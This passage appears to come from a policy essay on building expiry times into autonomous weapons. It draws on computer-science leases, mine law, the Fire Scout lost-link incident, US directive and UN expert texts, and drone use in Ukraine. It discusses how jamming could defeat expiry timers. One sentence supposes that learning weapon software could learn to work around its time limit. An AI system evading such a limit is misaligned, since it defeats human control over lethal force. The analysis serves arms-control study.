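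Halpern and Moses use an example of two computers, recast here as two officers, to show how much a shared clock helps. Every message from Ruth to David arrives either at once or exactly one minute later, and both of them know this. At noon Ruth sends a message that does not mention the time. By 12:01 she is sure that David has it. If it reached him at 12:01, he cannot tell whether she sent it then or at noon, so he has to wait until 12:02 to be sure that she is sure. Each further level of knowledge takes another minute, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If Ruth writes the time on the message and they share a clock, it becomes common knowledge at 12:01.

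An armistice that sets an hour, as the one of November 1918 did, works in the same way. If the news is certain to reach every unit before eleven o'clock, then at eleven every unit can rely on the others to stop. If units do not need to stop at the same instant, a broadcast that reaches them all within ten minutes of one another gives them a weaker kind of common knowledge, which is enough for actions that must all happen within the same ten minutes.

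Both arrangements need messages that are sure to arrive. A cut-off unit has only its clock and whatever its commanders told it before they lost contact, so its orders have to include an expiry time from the start.

### The lease

A method for doing this came from work on shared computer files. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) deals with a network in which a central server holds the master copy of each file and workstations keep their own copies to save time. (This is Cary Gray, not the Gray of the two generals.) If someone changes the master, a workstation may keep using its old copy, much as a cut-off unit keeps following a stale order.

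A lease, as they define it, lets its holder use something on stated conditions until a fixed time. In their example, a workstation fetches a program and receives a ten-second lease on it. During those ten seconds, it can use its copy without asking the server. After that, it must ask the server to renew the lease before using the copy again. Anyone who wants to change the master copy has to wait until each leaseholder agrees or its lease runs out. If the server cannot reach a workstation, it waits for that workstation's lease to expire and then makes the change. A broken link can delay the change, but no workstation will treat an old copy as current.

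An alternative is to promise to tell people when something changes. The later version of the Andrew file system did this, in effect granting leases that never ended. If the server could not reach a workstation to report a change, it made the change anyway, and the workstation could go on using the old copy. A check every ten minutes limited the damage. Without that check, Andrew would have had the same problem as a government that relies on recall alone.

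The method depends on the clocks of both machines. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server will treat a lease as finished while the workstation is still using it. The opposite errors are harmless because they only make the workstation stop early. The grantor can therefore be sure the holder has stopped only after the term plus the greatest possible clock error has passed.

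Ordinary clock error is trivial for a weapon. A clock that ran slow by one part in 10,000 would add 26 seconds to a 72-hour term. Restarting the count would be much worse, because a weapon that began a new 72 hours after each reboot could keep fighting indefinitely if it rebooted before each term ended. Engineers would have to store the expiry time where a restart cannot erase it, and make the weapon stop if it cannot read that time.

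Each renewal should also state the hour it expires, so that a delayed copy, or one recorded and replayed, gives no extra time. Drones that relay renewals to one another must pass on the original hour and not start a new term. Otherwise a group that had lost contact with everyone else could keep itself authorised indefinitely.

Gray and Cheriton suggest that a server renew leases on widely shared files by broadcasting to every workstation at regular intervals. To change such a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the old lease to expire, so it does not need to know who holds one. A navy could likewise broadcast a signed renewal to its submersibles every few hours and stop broadcasting when peace came. It would not need to know how many were still working or where they were, and they would not have to reveal their positions by replying.

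The same paper covers a server that crashes and loses its records of leases. The server only has to have stored the longest term it ever granted and wait that long before changing anything. A government that lost its records of orders in a fire could do the same.

A lease can work where the generals fail because only the grantor, rather than both sides, has to be certain about the other. The grantor can be certain that the submersible has stopped once it has waited for the lease to expire. The submersible does not have to know that the war is over or that anyone else has stopped. The two governments still have to agree on a ceasefire, but their negotiators can sit in the same room.

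### Leys's 72 hours

Leys meant his faint radio signal for cases where a weak link survives, such as very low frequency radio, and his timer for cases where no link does. The timer puts a submersible on the defensive after 72 hours without confirmation that hostilities continue. The submersible then stays on alert but does not go after targets, and it fires only in self-defence.

For self-defence he uses the *Caroline* standard, from an 1842 letter by Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State. The need to use force must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

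The timer is effectively a lease with a 72-hour term that each confirmation renews. But in Leys's example both sides have lost all contact with their weapons, so no confirmation can arrive. The submersible will hunt for three days and then stop, however long the war lasts. The timer then works only as a fixed expiry date, which may be the best anyone can do without contact.

Leys quotes a 2012 US Defense Department directive that already required autonomous weapons to finish engagements within a time that fitted their commanders' and operators' intentions, or else to stop or ask a human before continuing. The quoted passage sets no specific time limit, so a commander who intended a weapon to fight until the enemy surrendered could have complied with it.

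The defensive setting suits some weapons better than others. A submersible can try to avoid an approaching ship. Leys also proposes that swarms of uncrewed weapons in a crisis should take the first hit before firing back unless human life is at risk. A submersible whose orders have lapsed could follow the same rule, though this would mean losing some hardware. A CAPTOR mine can only release its torpedo or hold it, so when its orders lapse it would have to do nothing, as some munitions already do.

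### Choosing the term

All the figures in this example are invented. The table assumes a fleet of 20 submersibles, each of which listens for a renewal every 12 hours and has a 0.3 chance of hearing it each time. A 24-hour term gives a submersible two attempts, and the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. Each submersible that still has authority to attack has a 1 per cent chance a day of attacking an enemy ship. The last column gives the worst case, in which all 20 renewed just before the ceasefire.

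| Term | Chance that every attempt in one term fails | Average time before a submersible first lapses | Chance of at least one attack after the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 49% | 1.7 days | 18% |
| 72 hours | 12% | 12.5 days | 45% |
| 7 days | 0.7% | 8 months | 76% |

A stale authority can last at most its full term, plus any clock error, after a ceasefire. A longer term makes the submersible more reliable in war but leaves more time for a wrongful attack.

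If a submersible whose orders have lapsed can resume hunting when it next receives a renewal, the second column also gives the share of time it spends on the defensive. With a 72-hour term, it would be hunting 88 per cent of the time, which many commanders might accept. If it shuts down for good at the first lapse, the third column matters more, and a 72-hour term would make it useless for a patrol of several months.

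Lengthening the term soon stops being worthwhile. In the example, going from a week to a month would remove a 0.7 per cent risk of lapse but add 23 days in which the submersible might attack after a ceasefire. Gray and Cheriton found the same with leases on files. A ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of its level without a lease, and total traffic was less than 5 per cent higher than with a lease that never ended.

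Listening for renewals more often makes an accidental lapse less likely without lengthening the time a stale order can stay in force. If the submersible listened every six hours, a 72-hour term would contain 12 attempts, and the chance that all of them failed would drop from 12 per cent to 1.4 per cent. But it might have to come near the surface more often, which would raise its risk of discovery. The term must also be longer than the gap between attempts. With an eight-hour term and a 12-hour gap, the submersible's orders would be lapsed a third of the time even if the link never failed.

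The grantor can also change the term as the war goes on. Gray and Cheriton let the server set a different term for each file and each workstation, and a navy could grant a week at a time during heavy fighting and a day at a time as peace came closer. If it switches to one-day renewals six days before a ceasefire, the last week-long authority and the last one-day renewal both run out one day after the ceasefire, so the wait drops from seven days to one. Hardly any submersible lapses early, because the week-long renewals are still running. The navy only has to see the ceasefire coming, which is usually possible when its government is negotiating it.

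Commanders will tend to choose terms that are too long. They have to deal with the problems caused by lapsed orders throughout the war, but a short term helps only once, at the end, and mostly benefits diplomats and the crews of enemy ships. The government that will have to answer for a broken ceasefire should therefore set the term, with commanders advising it.

### Bombers that turned back, and a submarine that did not have to

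The United States applied a similar principle to its nuclear bombers in the Cold War. From the late 1950s, bombers that Strategic Air Command launched on a warning of attack were to fly only as far as a set point outside Soviet territory, then turn back unless they received a coded order to go on. The Air Force called this positive control, and newspapers called it "fail-safe".

Commanders could get the bombers off the ground before an attack destroyed them on their runways, without committing the country to war. If the warning was false, or the radio failed, the crews came home. Their authority ended at a point on the map rather than at a set time, but as with a lease, a lost message meant that they did not attack. Once a crew had received the order to go on, only a recall could stop it.

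According to the usual account, the Soviet submarine B-59 operated under the opposite rule in October 1962. Its officers had heard nothing from Moscow for two days but kept all their authority. If that account is right, Arkhipov's refusal was the only remaining check on a launch.

The account is open to doubt. Leys cites a 2005 study by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya for the refusal, but a 2017 newspaper article for the claims that B-59 could fire without asking Moscow and that one officer's refusal could block a launch. The story that the captain nearly fired comes largely from Vadim Orlov, an officer on board who told it decades later, and other veterans of the Soviet submarine force have questioned it. The difference between the two defaults does not depend on how close B-59 came to firing.

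A lease would have helped only if its term had been short enough. After two days of silence, a 24-hour authority to use the nuclear torpedo would have lapsed, but Leys's 72-hour authority would still have been in force. Falling back to self-defence only would not have helped either, because the officers thought the Americans were attacking them and were deciding whether to fire in self-defence. A lease could have removed the danger only if all authority to use the nuclear torpedo had lapsed and the crew could not have used it without a new order.

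### If the enemy jams the renewals

A serious objection to orders that expire is that they give the enemy a stronger reason to jam military radio, which it already wants to do. If submersibles in a strait stop when they hear nothing, a navy that jammed their renewals for long enough could take its ships through. The Soviet Union could in principle have turned back the bombers in the same way, by blocking one order.

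Leys answers a related objection, that his timer could make a weapon hold fire when an attack would be lawful and useful. He replies that wrongly firing may break the law and widen the conflict, while wrongly holding fire does neither. This argument is persuasive in a crisis or near a ceasefire, but much weaker in the middle of a long war, when a navy that holds fire can lose ships and sailors. He also argues that a military unable to ensure basic communications security is unlikely to win anyway. But that reply concerns hacking, and an enemy can jam a signal it cannot forge. His own example assumes that both sides have lost their communication links.

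Longer terms help against weak jamming. If the enemy cuts the chance of hearing each renewal from 0.3 to 0.05, the chance that the submersible misses every attempt is 74 per cent over a 72-hour term, 49 per cent over a week and 5 per cent over a month. The month-long term withstands this jamming, but it also leaves the submersible hunting for up to a month after a ceasefire. No term is long enough if the enemy can block the signal completely. However, the enemy would have to block it for the whole term, because a single renewal restarts the term, and steady jamming would reveal the jammer's position.

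The value of a lapse to self-defence depends on what the weapon is for. Guns that protect a ship from missiles do the same job in either setting, so an enemy gains almost nothing by jamming their renewals. But a submersible meant to close a strait serves no purpose once it stops attacking passing ships, so jamming its renewals gives the enemy the free passage it wants. For such a weapon, the objection mostly stands.

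A weapon that is still allowed to defend itself can also be tricked into firing. Leys imagines an armed group putting a targeting radar on the roof of a school to draw an attack from an Israeli Harpy drone. After a ceasefire, someone who wanted to restart the war could try a similar trick on a weapon whose orders had lapsed, by making it detect an attack that was not happening. Requiring the weapon to take the first hit before firing back would help, because a false radar signal does no damage.

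Giving different weapons different terms answers more of the objection than either of these. Ship defences could have long terms, because they fire only at something coming towards them. Weapons that hunt for targets need shorter terms, with perhaps the shortest in busy waters, where an encounter after a ceasefire is most likely. Nuclear weapons should have no standing authority, as was the case with the bombers. A navy could also keep some crewed submarines in the same strait, so that an enemy could not clear it by jamming the renewals.

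The navy can also make each renewal last for a random period of between two and seven days, so that the enemy cannot tell when its jamming has worked and has to jam for a full week to be safe. When the war ends, the government can tell the other side that all its own weapons will have stopped by a certain hour seven days later, without revealing the individual terms. Both sides can plan their ceasefire around that hour even if no message reaches the weapons.

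## Making weapons harmless when their time runs out

A weapon still carries its explosives after its authority to attack lapses, so its makers have to decide beforehand what it will do then. Mines provide the longest record of this problem because they have so often outlasted the wars in which armies and navies laid them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, classes mines that explode on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A passing person or ship sets them off without anyone approving the explosion.

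### Time limits in mine law

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 dealt with automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Unanchored mines had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, and anchored mines as soon as they broke loose from their moorings.

The one-hour rule resembles Leys's timed switch, since the countdown starts when human control ends and the mine needs no message. But the Convention set no specific time limit for a mine that stayed on its mooring. For those, the warring states promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time, to warn shipping about fields they no longer watched, and to remove their mines after the war. The Convention's wording does not cover a moored launcher like the CAPTOR, because it fires without contact.

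On land, states began with a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. They soon found the protocol inadequate and in 1996 adopted a stricter version, Amended Protocol II. It limits failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, which usually land in areas that are unlikely to be fenced off. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that makes it inert, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

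The rules for other mines are less strict. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without any timer if they fence, mark and watch the field and clear it before they leave. The protocol excuses them from these duties if enemy action forces them off the ground, even though nobody then remains to warn the people who live there. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible", with a backup that stops them working once they no longer serve their military purpose. A mine cannot detect when that happens, so in practice an engineer has to set a time limit in days.

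### How a mine stops working

When someone steps on a traditional landmine, a plate moves down and a pin strikes a cap, which sets off the main charge. This mechanism needs no electrical power, so the mine may still work decades later. To make a mine expire, designers have to make it depend on something that runs out.

American scatterable mines use a clock and a battery to destroy themselves. Before launch, a soldier selects a life of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Releasing the mine activates its battery, and the mine arms itself after a short delay that gives it time to land and settle. When the chosen time is nearly up, the clock closes a circuit and the mine explodes. Army engineers assume that the mines in a field will start exploding after 80 per cent of their set life.

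The battery also serves as a backup, because these mines fire electrically and will not explode underfoot once it is flat. If the clock fails but the battery is good, the mine stays dangerous until the battery runs down, which takes some months at most. If the battery fails early, the mine cannot destroy itself, but it also cannot go off in the normal way.

Many sea mines have a steriliser, a device that breaks the firing circuit or drains the battery after a set time. The mine stays on the seabed with its explosive intact. The 1996 protocol distinguishes between self-neutralisation, in which a mechanism makes the mine inoperable, and self-deactivation, in which an essential part such as a battery runs out for good. Self-deactivation is the safer backup for a weapon that has been out of contact for months, because a battery will run down even if other parts have failed, while a neutralising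 mechanism has to work when the time comes.

### How often the mechanisms fail

If an army scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the 1996 limits, up to 1,000 of them will not have exploded after 30 days. After 120 days, at most 10 will still work, and the rest will look the same. There is then about a 1 per cent chance that a leftover mine disturbed by a villager is live, though old explosive can be dangerous even in a mine that no longer works. A clearance team has to treat all 1,000 as live. The cost of clearance therefore depends mostly on the 10 per cent limit on unexploded mines, while the danger to passers-by depends mostly on the 1 in 1,000 limit on mines that still work.

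American officials claimed a far higher reliability for their self-destruct mechanism, about 99.99 per cent, based on tests of tens of thousands of mines. American forces scattered about 118,000 of these mines during the Gulf War of 1991, so at that rate about 12 should have failed to self-destruct.

In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, published a review of that use. It reported that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found nearly 2,000 American scatterable mines, about 1.7 per cent of all those laid in the theatre. Other sectors may have held more. The 1.7 per cent is within the 10 per cent that states accepted five years after the war, but well over a hundred times what the official rate implied.

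The two figures may differ partly because each side counted different mines. The official rate, like the 1996 limits, covers only mines that armed. A mine that never armed, perhaps because its battery did not start, does not count as a failure of the self-destruct mechanism, but somebody still has to clear it from the sand. Both figures could therefore be right, but the contractor's is more useful to the people who live there.

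Field conditions are also harsher than tests. Mines spend years in storage, aircrews under fire release them at the wrong height or speed, and some land on rock or sink into soft sand. Figures from clearance teams have the opposite bias, because mines that destroyed themselves leave little to find and the teams see almost nothing but failures. A team cannot work out a failure rate without knowing how many mines fell in its area, and laying records from a fast-moving war are often poor.

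Showing that a failure rate is very low also takes many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10 mines fail, a tester needs 29 successes in a row, and about 3,000 to be as confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail. A navy can afford 3,000 tests of a cheap mine but not of a large submersible, although engineers could test the submersible's expiry circuit thousands of times on a bench. Even 3,000 successes would be weak evidence of reliability if all the circuits came from one good batch.

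The mechanisms worked better at sea at the end of the Vietnam War. In May 1972 American aircraft mined the approaches to Haiphong with mines that would destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Under the Paris agreement of January 1973 the United States agreed to clear them. It swept from February to July, with an interruption, and by the usual account set off just one mine. The timers had evidently destroyed or deactivated most of the others. The navy still had to sweep, because a shipowner cannot see whether a mine on the seabed is dead.

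According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states decided that the 1996 approach, including its timers, was not enough for anti-personnel mines, and they banned those mines altogether in 1997. The 2008 treaty bans cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, but exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition detects and attacks a single object and can both self-destruct and self-deactivate.

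### What the weapon does at the set hour

When its time runs out, a mine can do little except explode or go inert, while a vehicle has more options, each of which moves the danger to someone else.

| At expiry the weapon | Civilians | Clearance teams | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| explodes | are at risk if they are close at that hour | have little to remove unless it fails | loses it, but the enemy cannot easily study it |
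| goes inert where it is | may find and handle its explosive | cannot tell it from a live one | usually loses it, perhaps to the enemy |
| lands or surfaces | can walk or sail up to a loaded weapon | can find it easily, especially with a beacon | may recover it if the enemy does not get there first |
| returns to base | are at risk if it crashes on the way | have nothing to do if it arrives | keeps it, but may reveal the base |
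| stays armed for self-defence | may set it off by coming too close | cannot approach until somebody disarms it | keeps it, but it can still break a ceasefire |

Self-destruction suits small munitions on empty ground much better than it suits a large submersible. If a submersible blew up near an enemy warship on the first night of a ceasefire, the warship's captain could easily take the explosion for an attack. Flooding the hull would be quieter, but it would put a warhead on the seabed, where a trawler might catch it in a net.

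Going inert is safer for passers-by, but only if the warhead is made safe as well as the guidance system. A small attack drone whose flight battery runs out can no longer hunt, but it may be lying in a field with a live fuse. In many fuses, a barrier separates the detonator from the main charge until after launch. Designers could make this barrier close again at expiry and add a mark that clearance workers can see from a distance, which scattered mines lack.

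A weapon can also take these steps in sequence, starting with those its owner can reverse. A hypothetical submersible could stop hunting after 72 hours without a renewal, close the barrier in its warhead after seven days, and flood itself after 30. If its link came back on the fifth day, the owner would have lost only two days of hunting. Jamming would be less useful to an enemy, who would have to keep it up for a month to destroy the fleet.

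Once the war is over, it would be better for everyone if a submersible surfaced with a light and a beacon instead of flooding, since its owner or a neutral could collect it. If the war is still on, the enemy will collect it. The submersible's clock runs the same whether or not the war has ended, so a navy that cannot send word to its submersibles will probably prefer to have them flood. It could then give the other side their likely positions, as the drafters of 1907 wanted for abandoned minefields.

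Soldiers sometimes have their own reasons for wanting weapons to expire. An army that scatters mines in front of an enemy may want to advance over the same ground two days later, so its commander has a reason to give the mines a short life. He does not have that reason to limit the life of a submersible in a distant strait.

### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) replaced the 2012 directive that Leys quoted. It still requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time its commanders and operators intend, and now also within the geographic area they intend. A weapon that cannot do so must still either stop or get input from an operator, so one that is cut off must stop.

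However, the rule applies to individual engagements, and a weapon could continue its mission after ending one. A submersible could break off a chase because a cruiser had left its area, then attack the next ship that came in. The new directive still sets no maximum time.

The directive also excludes mines, so a moored launcher classified as a mine is exempt from a rule that would apply if it were classified as an uncrewed vessel. It could sink a submarine after a ceasefire in either case. American policy sets separate rules for landmines, but a navy buying a new weapon would have some reason to classify it as a mine.

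Another provision requires the department to be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems in weapons that show unintended behaviour. This would help with a drone that attacked the wrong kind of vehicle, but it is less clear that it would cover a submersible that, a week after the war ended, attacked the kind of ship it was designed to attack. Unless deactivation is automatic, it also depends on a working link.

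The strongest safeguard may be the approval process, because officials could refuse any weapon without an expiry time. Most new American autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and senior approval again before they enter service. The exemptions include weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack under an operator's supervision, but these could also most safely be given a long time before they expire.

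In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The article calls for tighter definitions and gives an example that amounts to a small-scale stale order. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. The article considers it unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation.

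A time limit on the target as well as on the mission would settle this case. The commander could authorise an attack on that formation, in that place, for the next 25 minutes. After that, each drone would have to get a new order or return. An American commander can already set such a limit, but the 2023 directive does not require one.

Just Security also describes weapons that humans control by choice. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under human supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. A military can drop this kind of restriction overnight if it is only procedural, and an operator cannot apply it to a drone after losing contact. An expiry therefore has to be built into the weapon.

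### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on how long and over what area each one operates, how many attacks it makes, and what it attacks. It would allow them to attack only targets that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and only in places without civilians.

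The argument for the time limit rests on existing law. A commander who launches an ordinary strike checks that the target is lawful at that moment. With an autonomous weapon, he doesn't know what it will hit or when. So before activating it, he has to satisfy himself that any strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, even after changes he could reasonably foresee. This becomes harder the longer the weapon is active.

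The ICRC is mainly concerned with civilians who move into the area, but its reasoning also applies to ceasefires. Under the law of war, an attacker may strike an object only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. If negotiators are already meeting, an end to the fighting is foreseeable. A commander who sends out a submersible for three months during peace talks would struggle to vouch for the lawfulness of its last attack.

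The ICRC wants a human to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. If that is not possible, the weapon must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism. In its discussion of precautions, the ICRC's paper adds a backup that ends the weapon's operation "when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched". This is nearly the wording of the 1996 rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines, and it has the same weakness. Without a number of days and a permitted failure rate, nobody can show whether a manufacturer has complied.

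In the ICRC's view, fitting a weapon with one of these mechanisms does not by itself satisfy an attacker's duty to take precautions. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that lets a human intervene and would harm fewer civilians, the law may require the commander to choose it.

### What the Geneva experts agreed

Since 2017, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva through a Group of Governmental Experts under the CCW, the treaty that also governs mines. The group adopts everything by consensus. In its 2023 report, it concluded that states should limit the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

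The 18 December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more detailed. Under it, states should ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting how long and where it operates and how many attacks it can make on its own. They should also ensure that people can switch such weapons off in time "and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

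The words "and/or" greatly weaken that clause, because a state could comply by building a weapon that stops on command but keeps operating when the command cannot reach it. The ICRC's version is better because it requires an automatic mechanism wherever human deactivation is not feasible. The draft also said only that states "should" take these measures.

Another clause in the draft would have prevented a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning. Those parameters include its expiry time. Without such a rule, software that learns during a mission could in principle learn to work around the time limit, because a weapon that stops early destroys fewer targets.

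The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The ICRC (2026) had called this description essential in an August paper and urged states not to weaken it.

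In a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explains that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can attack on its own when its link fails would therefore count, even if its operators normally approve every strike.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that when components are "operating together" in a network, people cannot always say in advance what the weapon system consists of. One sensor may detect a target, a program elsewhere may analyse the data, and a third machine may fire, and these machines can change from one attack to the next.

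A drone whose time had run out might stop attacking but keep passing targets to a launcher that was still authorized to fire. The time limit therefore has to apply to whichever machine fires. The safest rule would be for each target report to carry its own expiry time, so that no launcher can act on old data.

The experts changed much of the text in the last days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version dropped references to design and development, which matter for expiry because engineers have to build in a self-deactivation mechanism at the design stage. It also dropped references to predictability and reliability, which matter because a rule on failure rates is a rule about reliability.

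Human Rights Watch does not list the clauses on duration and deactivation among those lost. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later said the adopted elements still specified how humans exercise control. Some form of the clauses therefore probably survived, though Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute.

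The text is not yet binding, whatever its exact wording. Before the elements were adopted, Turkey stated for the record that they created no new legal obligations and that even the paragraphs with "must" only restated states' existing duties. It also held that the paragraph on mission parameters, now 36D, allows a weapon to act on its own within limits that a human authorised beforehand. On that reading, a submersible ordered to sink warships until recalled would stay within its limits for as long as it worked, if no recall came.

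### Two more years of talks

In November 2026 the states in the CCW met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. Because the CCW works by consensus, their opposition blocked it.

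The compromise gives the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. They are to keep developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form in 2028, which could be a binding protocol, A News reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

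The experts could use those two years to add numerical limits to the text, as states did for mines in 1996. They could set a maximum time without contact for each class of weapon and a maximum share that may still be able to attack after that time. Military powers that reject a binding treaty might still accept such technical standards, since a working expiry also protects their forces from their own weapons. They may be less willing to let outsiders check the failure rates, because an enemy could also learn from the test results how long to jam the weapons.

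Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the CCW, as the opponents of anti-personnel mines did in 1997. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and the Assembly does not need consensus. But the ICRC notes that anti-personnel mines are still hard to eliminate because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the states most likely to send autonomous weapons where they cannot be contacted.

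## Recalling drones and swarms when links are jammed

A drone usually receives a recall order over the same radio link its pilot uses to fly it, and the enemy tries to jam that link throughout a war. If the link fails, the drone follows the lost-link behaviour its makers programmed before takeoff.

### What a drone does when its link fails

Most uncrewed aircraft do one of four things, or a combination, such as circling for ten minutes and then flying home.

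| Lost-link behaviour | During the war | After a ceasefire that its owner cannot announce to it |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and wait | It may regain the link, but it burns fuel and is easy to shoot down | It attacks nobody, but comes down with its weapons if the link never returns |
| Return to base | The owner keeps it, if it can still navigate and the base has not moved | It does what a recall would have told it to do |
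| Land | The enemy may capture it | It leaves a loaded weapon on the ground |
| Continue the mission | Jamming does not stop it | It attacks |

A drone that circles, returns or lands when it loses its link does not need a recall, because losing the link has much the same effect. Armies that want to defeat jamming program their drones to continue the mission instead. Their engineers treat a lost link as normal, so it never triggers a fallback, and they may leave out the receiver to save weight and money. The drones that cope best with jamming are therefore usually the most likely to miss a recall.

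Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are an exception, because the cable can't be jammed. The pilot can call off an attack as long as the cable is unbroken. Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

Lost-link behaviour is also easy to change. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), points out that a software update can greatly expand what a weapon does a week after a military buys it. A drone that flies home after losing its link in May could continue its attack in June, and an enemy negotiating a ceasefire could not tell the difference from the airframe.

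### The Fire Scout, August 2010

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, at Patuxent River in Maryland. Its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The Navy had programmed the aircraft to return to base if that happened, but it turned north-west and flew 23 miles into the restricted airspace around Washington, according to FlightGlobal (2010).

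Reports differ on how long the Navy's Fire Scout flew uncontrolled and what it should have done. Grams luftfartsblogg's *UAV on the loose due to lost link* (2010), a repost of an aviation association's news item, gives about 20 minutes, while ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reported that the software should have landed it, while Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reported that it should have circled. The Navy's version, which a Navy commander repeated to the New York Times, seems the most reliable.

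The operators regained control of the helicopter by switching to another ground control station, then landed it at Webster Field, an outlying part of the same air station. The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) also mentions an "unfortunate user action". The helicopter was apparently unarmed, and no crewed aircraft reported a conflict with it. A Navy spokesman put it about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. At its average speed of between 46 and 69 miles an hour, it could have reached the city within an hour.

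The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but that flying gave little evidence about this fault, because the lost-link program runs only when the link fails. A navy that relies on such a program has to cut the link on purpose, many times and at different points in a flight, to learn whether it works.

A second station could reach the Fire Scout because nobody was jamming it and its receiver still worked. When no station can reach an aircraft, its owner may have to shoot it down. According to Engadget, the US Air Force had to take down one of its own MQ-9 Reaper drones in Afghanistan in September 2009. This is possible with a large aircraft that shows up on radar, but much harder with a small drone flying low over a battlefield.

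### Drones that finish an attack without a link

In Ukraine, both armies routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. A pilot finds and marks a target, and software then steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the link.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, that its reporters watched. The pilot selected a car on a dirt road, the software locked on, and the drone followed the car after he let go of the control stick. The onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. The maker, The Fourth Law, says that humans always select the target, and dozens of Ukrainian units use the drone. The company also claims that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times, but it has a commercial interest in that figure. Ukraine's defence ministry, also an interested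 party, reported in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, which fits with how common the technology has become.

If a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, says his drones are no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of artillery shells. The comparison is fair for a ceasefire because neither a drone nor a shell can be recalled in its last seconds, but both are used up almost at once. If the drone misses, its explosive is still dangerous to whoever finds it.

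Long-range drones are a bigger problem. Kostiantyn Kryvolap, an aviation expert interviewed for 24 Канал's *Бьют на 2000 километров*, infers that all of Ukraine's long-range drones now carry AI and that pilots hardly ever control the end of the flight, because a steady link is so hard to keep deep inside Russia. This is not an official description. At an assumed 180 kilometres an hour, a drone needs about 11 hours to fly 2,000 kilometres. If negotiators signed at five in the morning for a ceasefire at eleven, as in 1918, a drone that took off at one that morning would hit its target at about noon. Governments using such drones must either be able to turn them back or start the ceasefire after the last drone already in the air would reach its target.

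### Drones that choose their own targets

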